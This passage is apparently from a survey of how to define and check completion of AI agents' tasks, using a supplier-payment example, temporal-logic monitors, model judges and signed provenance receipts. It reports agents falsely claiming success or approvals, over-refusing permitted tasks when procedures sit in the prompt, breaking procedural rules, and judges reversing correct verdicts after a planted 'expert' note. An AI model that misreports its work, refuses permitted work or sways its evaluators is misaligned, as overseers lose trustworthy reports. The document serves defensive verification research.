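Treating errors as zeros would seriously mislead the manager here. If the bank service timed out and the software recorded the firm's cash as zero, the agent would report a shortfall of €425,000. If the payables database failed and the software recorded the invoices as zero, the agent would report that the firm could pay with €392,000 to spare. An empty match is harder to classify because it could mean that nothing is due or that nobody has entered this week's invoices. The contract's author has to decide which reading is safe for each source, based on how complete its records are.

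When required evidence is not resolved, Song permits only an abstention or an escalation that names the missing item. Abstaining means withholding a conclusion and saying that the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory. Escalating means passing the decision to an accountable person. Clarifying is a separate response, in which the agent asks the requester what an unclear request means. In the supplier case, an agent without a bank balance should abstain. An agent that finds two large invoices that may be duplicates could escalate to the head of finance to decide whether to pay both. If the agent can't tell whether "suppliers" includes the landlord, it should ask the manager.

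Recording all three as "could not complete" would hide what needs fixing. Repeated abstentions might point to an unreliable source, while frequent clarifying questions suggest that people are wording their requests badly. Song also counts avoidable abstentions, where the agent had the evidence and authority to answer but declined. Without that count, an agent could pass every safety test by handing all its work to a person.

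The complete contract has five parts, written (C, I, A, V, G). C covers the context and preconditions, including the required evidence and the caller's authority. I covers the requests the contract applies to. A is the set of acceptable outcomes, which may include a justified abstention. V is the procedure that produces the verdict. G sets limits on cost, time and tool calls and lists prohibited actions.

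The verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. It is indeterminate when the checker cannot reach a conclusion, for example because it has lost its own connection to the database. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for rules about safety or abstention. For rules about quality, Song leaves these runs out of the pass rate and reports them separately.

The procedure also combines code with a model judge. Code checks things like permissions, citations and arithmetic, while the judge scores qualities that code can't measure, such as whether an explanation is faithful to the evidence. A run must pass both. A strict supporter of the second view would reject the judge's score as a success condition and limit the contract to what code can check. That would make the verdict repeatable, but a badly explained answer could pass.

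Song acknowledges that the paper contains no controlled experiment. The power-allocation program is real but does not involve a language model, and the other case study uses invented figures to illustrate the method. The evidence statuses are worth adopting because the error they prevent is easy to demonstrate, but how often they would improve an agent's results is unknown.

### Rules about the order of events

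To verify that an agent followed a procedure, code has to check the trace as well as the final state, because two runs can end with the same refund on record even if only one agent got approval first.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a system for this purpose. They express rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software turns each rule into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads events one at a time.

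For the rule "no refund before approval", the automaton starts in the state "not approved". An approval moves it to "approved", where a refund is allowed. A refund before approval moves it to "violated", which it can never leave. In live use, the system checks each call before the tool runs, so it can block an unapproved refund. It can also enforce numerical limits. In one example, an agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund when the limit is $42, and the system rejects the call.

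Some rules require a later action, for instance that the agent must send a confirmation after every refund. An agent hasn't broken this rule while there is still time to send the confirmation. ContrAgent keeps the obligation open, reminds the agent of it at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't comply. An agent that says it is finished while an obligation is open is therefore wrong under its contract.

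Each contract also separates the agent's duties from assumptions about its environment. If a policy service fails to supply the valid authorisations that the contract assumes, the record shows a failed assumption rather than a failure by the agent.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit operating procedures that permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

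| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agents refuse too much. They completed 87% of permitted tasks when the procedure had one or two constraints, but only 18% when it had ten or more. With ContrAgent, they always completed at least 77%. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, agents with the procedure in the prompt avoided only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%, so enforcing the rules in code didn't make up for the model's weaker ability.

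The checker can also catch only violations that its rules cover. When Xiao and colleagues ran it over 5,435 recorded traces in which an agent had done something forbidden, it caught about 75%. They attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, because the checker almost never misread an event. It also examines only the agent's calls and messages, and misses harms that depend on the meaning of what the agent wrote.

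Blocking a forbidden call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. SOTERIA (He et al.) tries to prevent this by checking the whole plan first. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, and a program verifier looks for any path through it that would break a rule. For example, one plan cancels a reservation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but the policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The verifier finds that the plan could cancel without this check and rejects it before the agent calls any tools. During the run, a monitor checks each call again in case the agent departs from its plan.

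Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a breach with SOTERIA, compared with 52% without any safeguard and 56% with the best alternative. The average cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. Across all 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues recorded no breaches with SOTERIA.

That perfect score is less informative than it appears, because the monitor blocked calls using the same formulas that defined a breach. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results. The score depended on the monitor, since GPT-5.4-mini with verified plans but no monitor still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks.

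These experiments also suggest how long it takes to write rules. A language model drafted the formulas from the policy documents, and He and colleagues checked them by hand. This took a few hours for each of the three groups of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas per group. That is little work for a service that handles thousands of refunds, but writing rules for a question that someone will ask only once could take longer than answering it by hand.

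### The supplier question as a contract

The most direct way to turn the manager's request into a condition is to write the desired result as an inequality:

cash − invoices due today ≥ €20,000

Code can evaluate this condition. On Friday, €412,000 − €405,000 = €7,000, so it is false. But it is the wrong test of whether the agent has finished. If the contract required the condition to be true, the correct answer, "no, €13,000 short", would count as failure. The agent could succeed only by changing the figures, perhaps by moving money into the account or postponing invoices, neither of which the manager wanted.

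The condition should require the agent to answer "yes" if cash minus invoices is at least €20,000, and otherwise to answer "no" and state the shortfall. Under this wording, "no, €13,000 short" passes and "yes, with €7,000 to spare" fails.

The agent must also include every invoice in its total. If it read only part of the list, the total could come to less than €392,000 and the agent would wrongly answer "yes". The checker can get its own list of invoice numbers from the payables database and compare it with the numbers in the agent's tool results. This is more complicated than writing "140 invoices" into the contract, but it will still work next Friday, when the number will be different.

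With sources, permissions and limits added, the first version of the contract looks like this:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1. Answer | "Yes" if cash − invoices due today ≥ €20,000; otherwise "no" with the shortfall |
| R2. Coverage | The total includes every unpaid supplier invoice due today, once each |
| R3. Sources | Cash comes from the bank service and invoices from the payables database |
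| R4. Order | The agent answers only after both lookups are resolved |
| R5. Permissions | The agent does not change any account, invoice or payment |
| Budget | At most 20 tool calls and ten minutes |
| Control | The manager approves changes to the contract; the agent cannot edit it |

An automaton can enforce R4 with four working states: neither source read, only the bank read, only the payables database read, and both read. It accepts an answer only in the last state. This check would not catch the error about the reserve, because an agent could read both sources in full and still compare the wrong amounts. R1 covers that error. The simplest way to enforce R5 is to give the agent read-only accounts.

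The contract also needs a terminal state for each way the run might end:

- **Success:** the agent answers, and all five clauses hold.
- **Failed:** the agent answers, but at least one clause does not hold.
- **Abstained:** a required value is unavailable, so the agent gives no answer and names the value.
- **Escalated:** the agent passes a decision to the head of finance, such as whether two invoices are duplicates.
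- **Clarification requested:** the agent asks the manager what part of the request means.
- **Aborted:** the budget runs out, or somebody cancels the run.

An abstention is not a success, but it may be the best result available, and the log should not record it as a failure.

Timing complicates R1. Suppose the agent reads the balance at 09:00 and a payment leaves the account at 09:05. If the checker queries the bank at 09:10, it will find a different balance and may reject an answer that was correct. It should compare the answer with the balance at the time the agent read it, either by asking the bank for the 09:00 figure or by using a stored copy of the bank's response that the agent cannot alter. The contract still has to set a maximum age for the balance and a time limit for retrying when a source fails, because neither can be worked out from the manager's request.

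The contract now meets Anthropic's proposed test for evaluation tasks, since two experts with access to the records should reach the same verdict. But it no longer covers dealing with a shortfall, which "make sure" might have included, so the agent can satisfy every clause and stop while the firm is still €13,000 short.

The contract also covers only one moment. If another invoice due that day arrives at 11:00, the 09:00 answer may no longer be right, but the run has already ended in success. The contract doesn't check whether the bank's payment system is working either, although "can pay" might have included that. The manager could add a clause about the payment system or schedule another check at noon. Acting on a shortfall would need a separate contract with wider permissions. Here the manager only wanted an answer, so these omissions are acceptable, but the manager should see them before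 approving the contract.

### One pass and many passes

The manager may want to ask the same question every morning, so a single successful run is not enough. Song recommends a measure called pass^k, introduced with the agent benchmark tau-bench. A tester runs each case k times, and the score is the share of cases in which every run passes. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts, so it shows whether an agent can succeed but not how reliably.

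If k runs are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that all k pass is pᵏ. An agent that passes 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing eight times in a row (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). To have a 95% chance of eight passes, it would need to pass 99.4% of individual runs (0.95^(1/8) ≈ 0.994), which means reducing its failure rate from 5% to 0.6%.

Independence between runs is a strong assumption, because an agent may fail the same hard cases every time. If it always passed 95% of the cases and always failed the other 5%, its average and its pass^8 score would both be 95%, whereas independent runs would give a pass^8 score of 66%. Testers therefore need to measure pass^8 with repeated runs rather than calculate it from the average.

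*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that agents' failures can be far from independent. In its experiment, pairs of agents worked in sequence on 18,000 missions, and code scored the results. Some pairs ran on the same model and others on different models. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions where at least one did. If two agents each failed 10% of their missions independently, both would fail in only about 5% of the missions where either did. In the experiment, one agent handed work to another, so the figure doesn't apply directly to one agent repeating a task. It is still a reason to test whether failures are related before multiplying success rates.

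The score also depends on what counts as a pass. Xiao and colleagues examined four runs per task by Claude 3.7 in tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation that Advani also used. When only the final database was checked, the model passed all four runs on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. Requiring the agent to obey 37 procedural rules as well reduced that share to zero in every domain.

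Most of that drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The model broke it in 97–99% of the runs that had reached the right final state. Without that rule, between 19% and 59% of tasks passed all four times. A person, not code, has to decide whether breaking such a rule should make a finished task count as unfinished.

Song suggests running each case three to five times before deciding whether to release a new version of an agent. The agent must follow rules about safety and abstention in every run, while a target such as 95% is enough for ordinary quality. Even five runs can miss a serious fault, since an agent that breaks a safety rule in 10% of independent runs has a 59% chance of completing all five without a breach. Running 20 cases five times each would miss a fault that appears in 3% of runs only about 5% of the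 time.

Repeated runs also reveal little if every case is easy. An agent that doesn't know about the €20,000 reserve will wrongly say the firm can pay when cash exceeds the invoices by less than that amount. If every test case has a larger surplus, the agent will pass every run and then give the wrong answer on this Friday. Song therefore requires test cases at the boundaries of each rule, along with cases where sources fail or someone tries to mislead the agent. For the supplier contract, at least one case should have a surplus of €19,999 and another exactly €20,000.

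## Third view: let a separate model or a person decide

Code can check whether a customer received a refund, but not whether the accompanying letter was fair. Clear reports and good web designs are also hard to check with code, because people can often recognise one without being able to write a true-or-false condition for it. People who hold the third view would have a separate model or a person judge such qualities rather than leave them out of the contract.

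Fixed conditions can also reject good work that their author did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for. In another test, the grading code penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected value was 96.124991…. A sensible judge would have accepted "96.12". The flight booking is less clear, because an airline might not want its agent to look for loopholes.

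The judge should be separate because agents are lenient about their own work. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised what they had produced even when a person would have called it mediocre. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous, since it too was a language model, but making it sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

Code still does better than a model judge when it can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. Its checking code agreed with people on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. Many important mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. The third view is therefore most persuasive for criteria that code can't express.

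### Turning a preference into a rubric

A model judge usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. In Anthropic's developer guide *Define outcomes*, the developer supplies a description of the result and a rubric. A grading model then explains which criteria the work passes or fails, and the agent revises the work, for up to three rounds by default. The grader has its own context window so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it.

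The guide recommends criteria like "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce inconsistent scores. But code could check the price column, and making a criterion more precise often removes the need for a judge. The criteria left for the judge are harder to define. The guide's sample rubric for a financial model includes both criteria that code could check and criteria that need a judge. Code could compare the long-term growth rate with a forecast for the economy, but deciding whether the growth assumptions are "reasonable" takes judgment, and two analysts might disagree.

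The engineer at Anthropic tried to make taste in web design gradable by replacing the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores to bring its judgments closer to the engineer's own. Scores generally rose as the agent revised its designs, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The rubric's wording also influenced the designs, which began to look alike after the engineer included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality".

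Anthropic advises developers to compare a model judge's scores closely with those of human experts, and to use a separate judge for each quality. It also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, so that it is less likely to invent a reason for a score.

### A judge that reads only the conversation

In May 2026, Anthropic added a command called /goal to Claude Code, its coding agent. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and Claude starts work. After each turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

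- **Not yet met:** Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the software clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** the software clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator can't open files, run commands or call any other tool, so Anthropic tells users to write conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. A good condition specifies a measurable end state, how Claude should prove it (for instance, "npm test exits 0") and anything that must not change along the way.

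This gives the user more evidence than the agent's own claim, because the conversation includes the output of real commands. If Claude says the tests pass but never ran them, the evaluator can see that the test output is missing. But Claude chooses which commands to run, and the evaluator can't run others to check its work. In Yang and colleagues' case of the outdated health check, an evaluator would have seen a real, positive result, and the only clue to the error would have been the version number in the output.

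A user can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the evaluator judges even this limit from Claude's reports of its progress in the conversation. If the evaluator counts reaching the twentieth turn as meeting the condition, the log will show the goal as achieved when the run only reached its limit.

Developers who want an independent check can attach a hook, which Claude Code runs at a set point, such as when Claude tries to stop. A command hook runs a script, while an agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and use tools for up to 50 turns before it decides. Anthropic describes agent hooks as experimental and recommends command hooks for production work, a position closer to the second view. A run can still end with its condition unmet, because by default Claude Code overrides a hook that has blocked Claude from stopping eight times in a row with no tool call in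 between.

### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

In March 2026, Anthropic published a design in which three agents build a complete application. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator writes the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and also tests the database behind it.

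Before each piece of work, called a sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. The generator writes code only after that. They agreed on 27 criteria for one sprint on a game's level editor. The evaluator then tests the result and scores its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults. A polished design therefore can't make up for a broken feature, as it could under Ye and Tan's weighted sum.

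The engineer tested the design with a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent running on Opus 4.5 took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three agents took six hours and cost $200, according to Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*, a commentary on the experiment. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game the engineer could play, although a large wall blocked the way through one level.

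This comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and the second run had about 22 times the budget. There was only one run of each kind, and the engineer who designed the system judged both. The evaluator's individual findings are better evidence. In a later test, the agents built a music production program, and the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, so someone looking only at the screen could have thought the feature was finished.

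The evaluator needed a lot of tuning to reach this standard. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It still missed some bugs in less visible features. It also couldn't process sound, which made it less useful for judging the music.

As the models improved, the engineer removed parts of the system:

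| Part | What the engineer did with it |
|---|---|
| Fresh context for each session | Dropped with Opus 4.5. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too soon when it believed its context window was nearly full |
| Sprints, with an agreement before each | Dropped with Opus 4.6, which could work for over two hours without them |
| Evaluator | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |
| Planner | Kept, because the generator built fewer features without it |

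Building the music program with this smaller system took about four hours and cost $124. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't reliably do the task alone. Developers therefore need to reconsider whether to use one with each new model. They also need to know what the model does reliably, which is difficult to learn without checking its work.

Another weakness of the agreement is that the user takes no part in it. If the planner misreads the request, the generator and evaluator may agree on precise criteria for the wrong product. A planner given the supplier question might decide that "make sure" includes moving money, and the evaluator would then fail an agent that only reported the shortfall.

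### Requiring evidence for each verdict

A judge can have the right records and still reach a conclusion they don't support. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Sauron that verifies each of the judge's claims before the claim can count towards a verdict.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One of the 30 criteria in the rubric is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. Sauron checks it as follows:

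1. An investigating model searches the final environment state and the trace, retrieving a small portion at a time. It finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a claim with a locator, the exact address of the source, such as a field in the stored data or an event in the trace.
3. Software retrieves the content at that address, and rejects the claim if it can't.
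4. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value or the order of two events, code checks it. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the retrieved content, and decides whether the content fully supports it.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, which stands only if verified claims support it. Here the two totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with other judges on 100 recorded runs by a personal assistant in a simulated environment. People had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. The score is F1, which combines the share of unmet criteria that a judge found with the share of its "unmet" verdicts that were correct. A perfect score is 1. A second test used 637 pairs of runs, with a fault planted in one run of each pair. All the judges in the table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Gandalf normally inspects the final state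 and Autorubric reads only the agent's answer, but the second test also included versions of both that received the full trace.

| Judge | F1 on the 100 runs | Correct on faulty runs | Wrong on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with trace | – | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with trace | – | 84% | 13% |

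Grading the 100 runs cost $298 with Sauron and $388 with Gandalf. Sauron cost about $3 per run, or 12 cents per criterion, which adds little to the cost of a large purchase but is expensive for a routine question.

Most of Sauron's accuracy came from access to the evidence. In a smaller test of 860 verdicts, removing its access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing claim verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The entire benefit of verification came from claims that needed interpretation. But access alone was not enough. In some of the planted faults, a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state. The extended version of Gandalf could inspect both the state and the trace, but it still flagged clean runs more often than these faulty ones.

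These results come from one agent model, Opus 4.8, and Sanayei and colleagues drew the runs from an internal collection. They also did not test agents trained to deceive Sauron. Text that an agent writes into a file could still mislead the checking models.

When Sauron runs out of budget before it can decide, it marks the criterion as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing. Song would call such a verdict indeterminate.

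Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and all but three of the differences were over what the criterion meant. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026, and the report gave only "May 22". Sauron marked the criterion unmet, while the human annotators accepted the date. More evidence would not have resolved this difference, because Sauron and the annotators had judged the same text.

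People also disagree with one another. The two annotators gave the same label to 95% of the criteria before a senior colleague settled the rest. If the colleague changed only the disputed labels, the annotators differed from the final labels on about 2.5% of the criteria on average. Sauron's 65 disagreements are also 2.5% of the total.

### When the judge and the agent share bad evidence

The main objection to the third view is that a separate judge may not be independent. If the agent has read an incomplete file and the judge sees only the agent's conversation, both can make the same mistake. Advani's model judges, which could read only transcripts, were little better than chance at identifying false successes.

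A judge with its own access to the environment can avoid some of these mistakes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when the supplied text lacks the decisive evidence, the judge has to obtain it by rereading files, querying the system or repeating important steps. These checks would expose a partial list or a change that never took effect, but not an error in the source, because the judge would read the same wrong record as the agent.

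A judge may also find the right evidence and then ignore it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four model judges the agent's full record and tools to inspect the completed work. Each judge assessed every case three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

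In the worst combination of judge and task type, the judge reversed 40% of its correct verdicts because of this false note. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and marked the run as failed. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge had likewise investigated and reached the right conclusion before abandoning it. The Claude judges also changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for more turns.

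Even a note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run still overturned about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judges were easier to talk into failing good work than into passing bad work. A note placed among the agent's own messages had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, so an agent's claim of success may sway a judge less than a remark from the person who set up the review.

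Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but did not eliminate them, and they also prevented some notes from correcting wrong verdicts. Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault influenced the judge much more than one asking it to look for the fault. A developer can therefore withhold any earlier reviewer's conclusion and ask the judge to check a particular point.

### What a person adds

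An accountable person may know things that aren't in any of the records. The supplier manager, for example, knows about the reserve and what "make sure" was meant to cover. The manager also has authority that a model judge lacks, and may accept a report with a missing year or reject one that meets every criterion but is no longer useful. Acceptance settles whether the firm will use the result, but the figures could still be wrong.

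Age of Product's *The AI Definition of Done*, a guide for software teams, distinguishes approval from review. Someone who clicks "send" on an unread draft has approved it, but a review requires a named person to read the draft and check its claims against a source. In the guide's example, a model writes a weekly update telling a potential customer that a security feature is in production. The team had dropped the feature three months earlier, but its title was still on an old ticket. The update went out because nobody was assigned to check it.

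The guide recommends that the team specify which claims to check, who checks them, against which source and by what method. For the weekly update, the manager who sends it compares every statement about a feature with the release notes. The guide estimates that this takes about four minutes a week. If two updates in a review period need correcting after they are sent, the team goes back to writing updates by hand until it has revised the standard.

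No measurements support this practical advice, and four minutes is only the guide's estimate. Anthropic considers expert human judgment the best available standard, but slow and expensive, and recommends using it mainly to check and adjust model judges. A person can also rely on the same bad evidence as the agent. If the manager had checked the update against the old ticket, the false claim would have passed, which is why the guide names the release notes as the source.

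### Judging the supplier answer

Suppose the payables database returns its results in pages, and the agent reads only the first page and wrongly answers "yes" based on the partial total. A /goal evaluator would see a bank balance, a list of invoices and a correct subtraction. Unless the output mentioned further pages, nothing in the conversation would reveal the error. A judge with read-only access to the database could count all 140 invoices and find that the agent's list was shorter.

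Sauron's method would make the judge prove this. To claim that the agent had included every invoice, the judge would need to give a locator for the complete list, not just the first page. Code could also check that the bank service returned €412,000. But if a clerk had forgotten to enter an invoice, the judge would see the same incomplete database as the agent. The manager might catch the omission by remembering a delivery from that supplier.

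If the contract left out the reserve, a model judge could verify both totals and still accept the wrong answer. The manager could correct that answer, but only by reading the calculation as well as the word "yes".

Code can already check clauses R1 to R5 of the supplier contract, so a judge's opinion should not override it on the arithmetic or the number of invoices. The third view adds two things that code can't supply:

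| Addition | Requirement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| R6. Clarity | The answer opens with "yes" or "no", explains any shortfall in plain terms and doesn't imply that the agent has made or delayed a payment | Model judge |
| Acceptance | The manager compares the balance, the invoice total and the reserve with their sources, then decides whether to rely on the answer | Manager |

The judge should receive the answer and the evidence, but not a note that the head of finance "has already confirmed we can pay". Such a note could lead the judge to reject a correct "no".

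The contract should also record acceptance separately from success. The agent may finish at 09:05 while the manager is in a meeting until noon, and its answer isn't wrong just because nobody has accepted it yet. If the manager rejects the answer, the log should record whether a figure was wrong or the manager had wanted the agent to find the missing €13,000.

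## Provenance tags: whether a recorded source proves a claim

Clause R3 of the supplier contract names the source for each figure, but a manager who reads only "the firm has €412,000" can't tell whether the agent used it. A provenance tag is a record attached to a value or claim that identifies its source, the tool call that returned it and the times involved. The tag for the bank balance might have eight fields:

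| Field | Entry for the bank balance |
|---|---|
| Value | 412,000 |
| Unit | Euros |
| Entity | The firm's current account |
| Source | Bank service |
| Tool call | Call 1 of this run |
| Data time | Friday 09:00, when the balance was true at the bank |
| Fetch time | Friday 09:00, when the agent retrieved it |
| Derivation | Copied |

The derivation field determines how to check the value. If the agent copied the value, a checker compares the digits with the tool's output. If the agent computed it, as with the €405,000 invoice total, the tag also lists the inputs and the operation so that the checker can repeat the calculation. If the agent inferred it, as when it decided that the landlord counts as a supplier, somebody has to judge the inference. The €20,000 reserve came from the contract rather than a tool, so its tag would name the version in which the manager approved it. The tag's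 two times match for a live balance, but a stored copy would have an earlier data time and might be too old to use.

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. In 2001, Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan distinguished a query result's why-provenance, the source records that account for it, from its where-provenance, the exact place from which the query copied a value. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, published a more general model called PROV. It describes entities, such as documents or numbers; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. In these terms, the €412,000 balance is an entity and the 09:00 query is the activity that produced it. The €405,000 total is another entity, linked to the 140 invoices it came from.

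PROV can record where something came from, but a false record can fit PROV's data model as well as a true one. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also ask how any record was produced and what protects it from later changes. They found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

### Sources that the agent cites itself

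How much a tag proves depends on which fields the agent could have made up. In the weakest design, the agent writes the whole tag as part of its answer, so it can invent the balance, the query and the time together. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) tests the effect of unchecked claims on 926 messages between agents, built from real runs. Of these, 712 were lies, such as a false claim that tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. A receiving agent that took the sender's word accepted all 712. Protocols that only confirm the sender's identity accepted between 682 and 712, because an agent can sign a false message with its real identity.

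A checker can also open the cited source. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) reports that refetching cited web pages exposed 78.4% of invented sources and took 200 to 500 milliseconds. Some pages change or block automated requests, so a failed check doesn't always mean the agent invented the source.

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about images with tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator. For each sentence of its answer, the model names the tool call, gives the source text and labels the sentence's relation to that text as quotation, compression (a faithful summary) or inference. The instructions for creating the training examples required the source text to appear character for character in the tool's output. Software that keeps its own copy of the output can check this almost instantly, and an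 invented quotation will fail.

A misleading quotation can pass a check for exact substrings. "12,000" is a substring of "412,000", so an agent that wrongly reported a balance of €12,000 could cite the bank's genuine output. Yu and colleagues therefore use a model judge to decide whether the tool call exists, whether the text comes from it and whether the relation between the text and the claim makes sense. The judge accepted all the provenance for 93.61% of the fully trained model's answers, compared with 77.53% after the first stage of training. These figures measure how often the model produced acceptable tags, not how often the judge would catch a forged one. Training took eight A100 graphics processors, but the finished model made fewer tool calls on the test set, 3,486 against 4,949 for a version trained without provenance.

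### Receipts from the software around the agent

A receipt is a provenance record made or signed by a system that the agent cannot write to. In Basu's design, the software that runs the tools produces one for every call:

1. The software runs the tool and records the time, the number of results, some extracted facts, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anybody alters the data.
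2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. It gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier. The model cites the identifier and labels each claim in its answer, for example as direct output, an inference or a statement that nothing was found.
4. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the model reports five emails from Alice and the receipt records three, the checker flags the claim. Basu tested the method on 1,800 constructed responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. Checking added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their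 detection rates average 87%. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than those agents actually make.

The signature in the printed receipt format covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Basu nevertheless writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A checker can avoid this problem by keeping the tool's raw output, whose hash is signed, and recounting the results.

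Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer. Those proofs take minutes per query, and a model that runs as intended can still produce a false statement. A claim backed by a receipt can also be false. Of the claims that Basu's checker rated as fully verified, 98.7% were correct, and most of the others repeated an error in the tool's output.

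A genuine receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. Somebody could attach Thursday's receipt for a bank balance to Friday's answer, and each would look valid on its own. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by recording the exact position of the claim in the answer, the exact position and version of its source, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that point. They then hash all of these together. A verifier recomputes this joint hash from the stored records, and it won't match if anyone has swapped one part for another.

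This check caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. Among claims moved from one answer to another, an ordinary citation plus a separate activity log caught 18%. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the joint hash caught 99%. Verification took about half a millisecond, while repeating the whole run to check that it produced the same trace took 17 seconds.

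Hu and colleagues use hashes without a secret key, so anyone who could rewrite the records could compute matching hashes. Their results assume that the software recording the run is trustworthy and out of the agent's reach.

### Records held by a separate service

Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) system removes the agent from record-keeping entirely. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and keeps an append-only log. Another component runs the important tool calls and reports their results directly to the signer, so the agent never describes them. The signer periodically publishes a signed hash of the whole log, and a short proof can then show that a particular record is in the log.

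An agent that claims its tests passed attaches records as evidence. The receiver verifies the signer's signature, confirms that the records are in the log and come from the sender's own run, and checks whether they establish the claim. The verdict is proven, unproven or failed. A result that the agent reported itself counts as unproven, even if the signer recorded the report accurately. In a test of this method, all 72 claims that relied on such reports were found unproven.

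PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All ten cited a real event that a later one had undone. In five of them, a set of tests passed, then failed after the code changed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. PCM also confirmed 76 of 78 honest claims. In both misses, the agent had reached a web server that answered "not found", and the system recorded that answer as an error.

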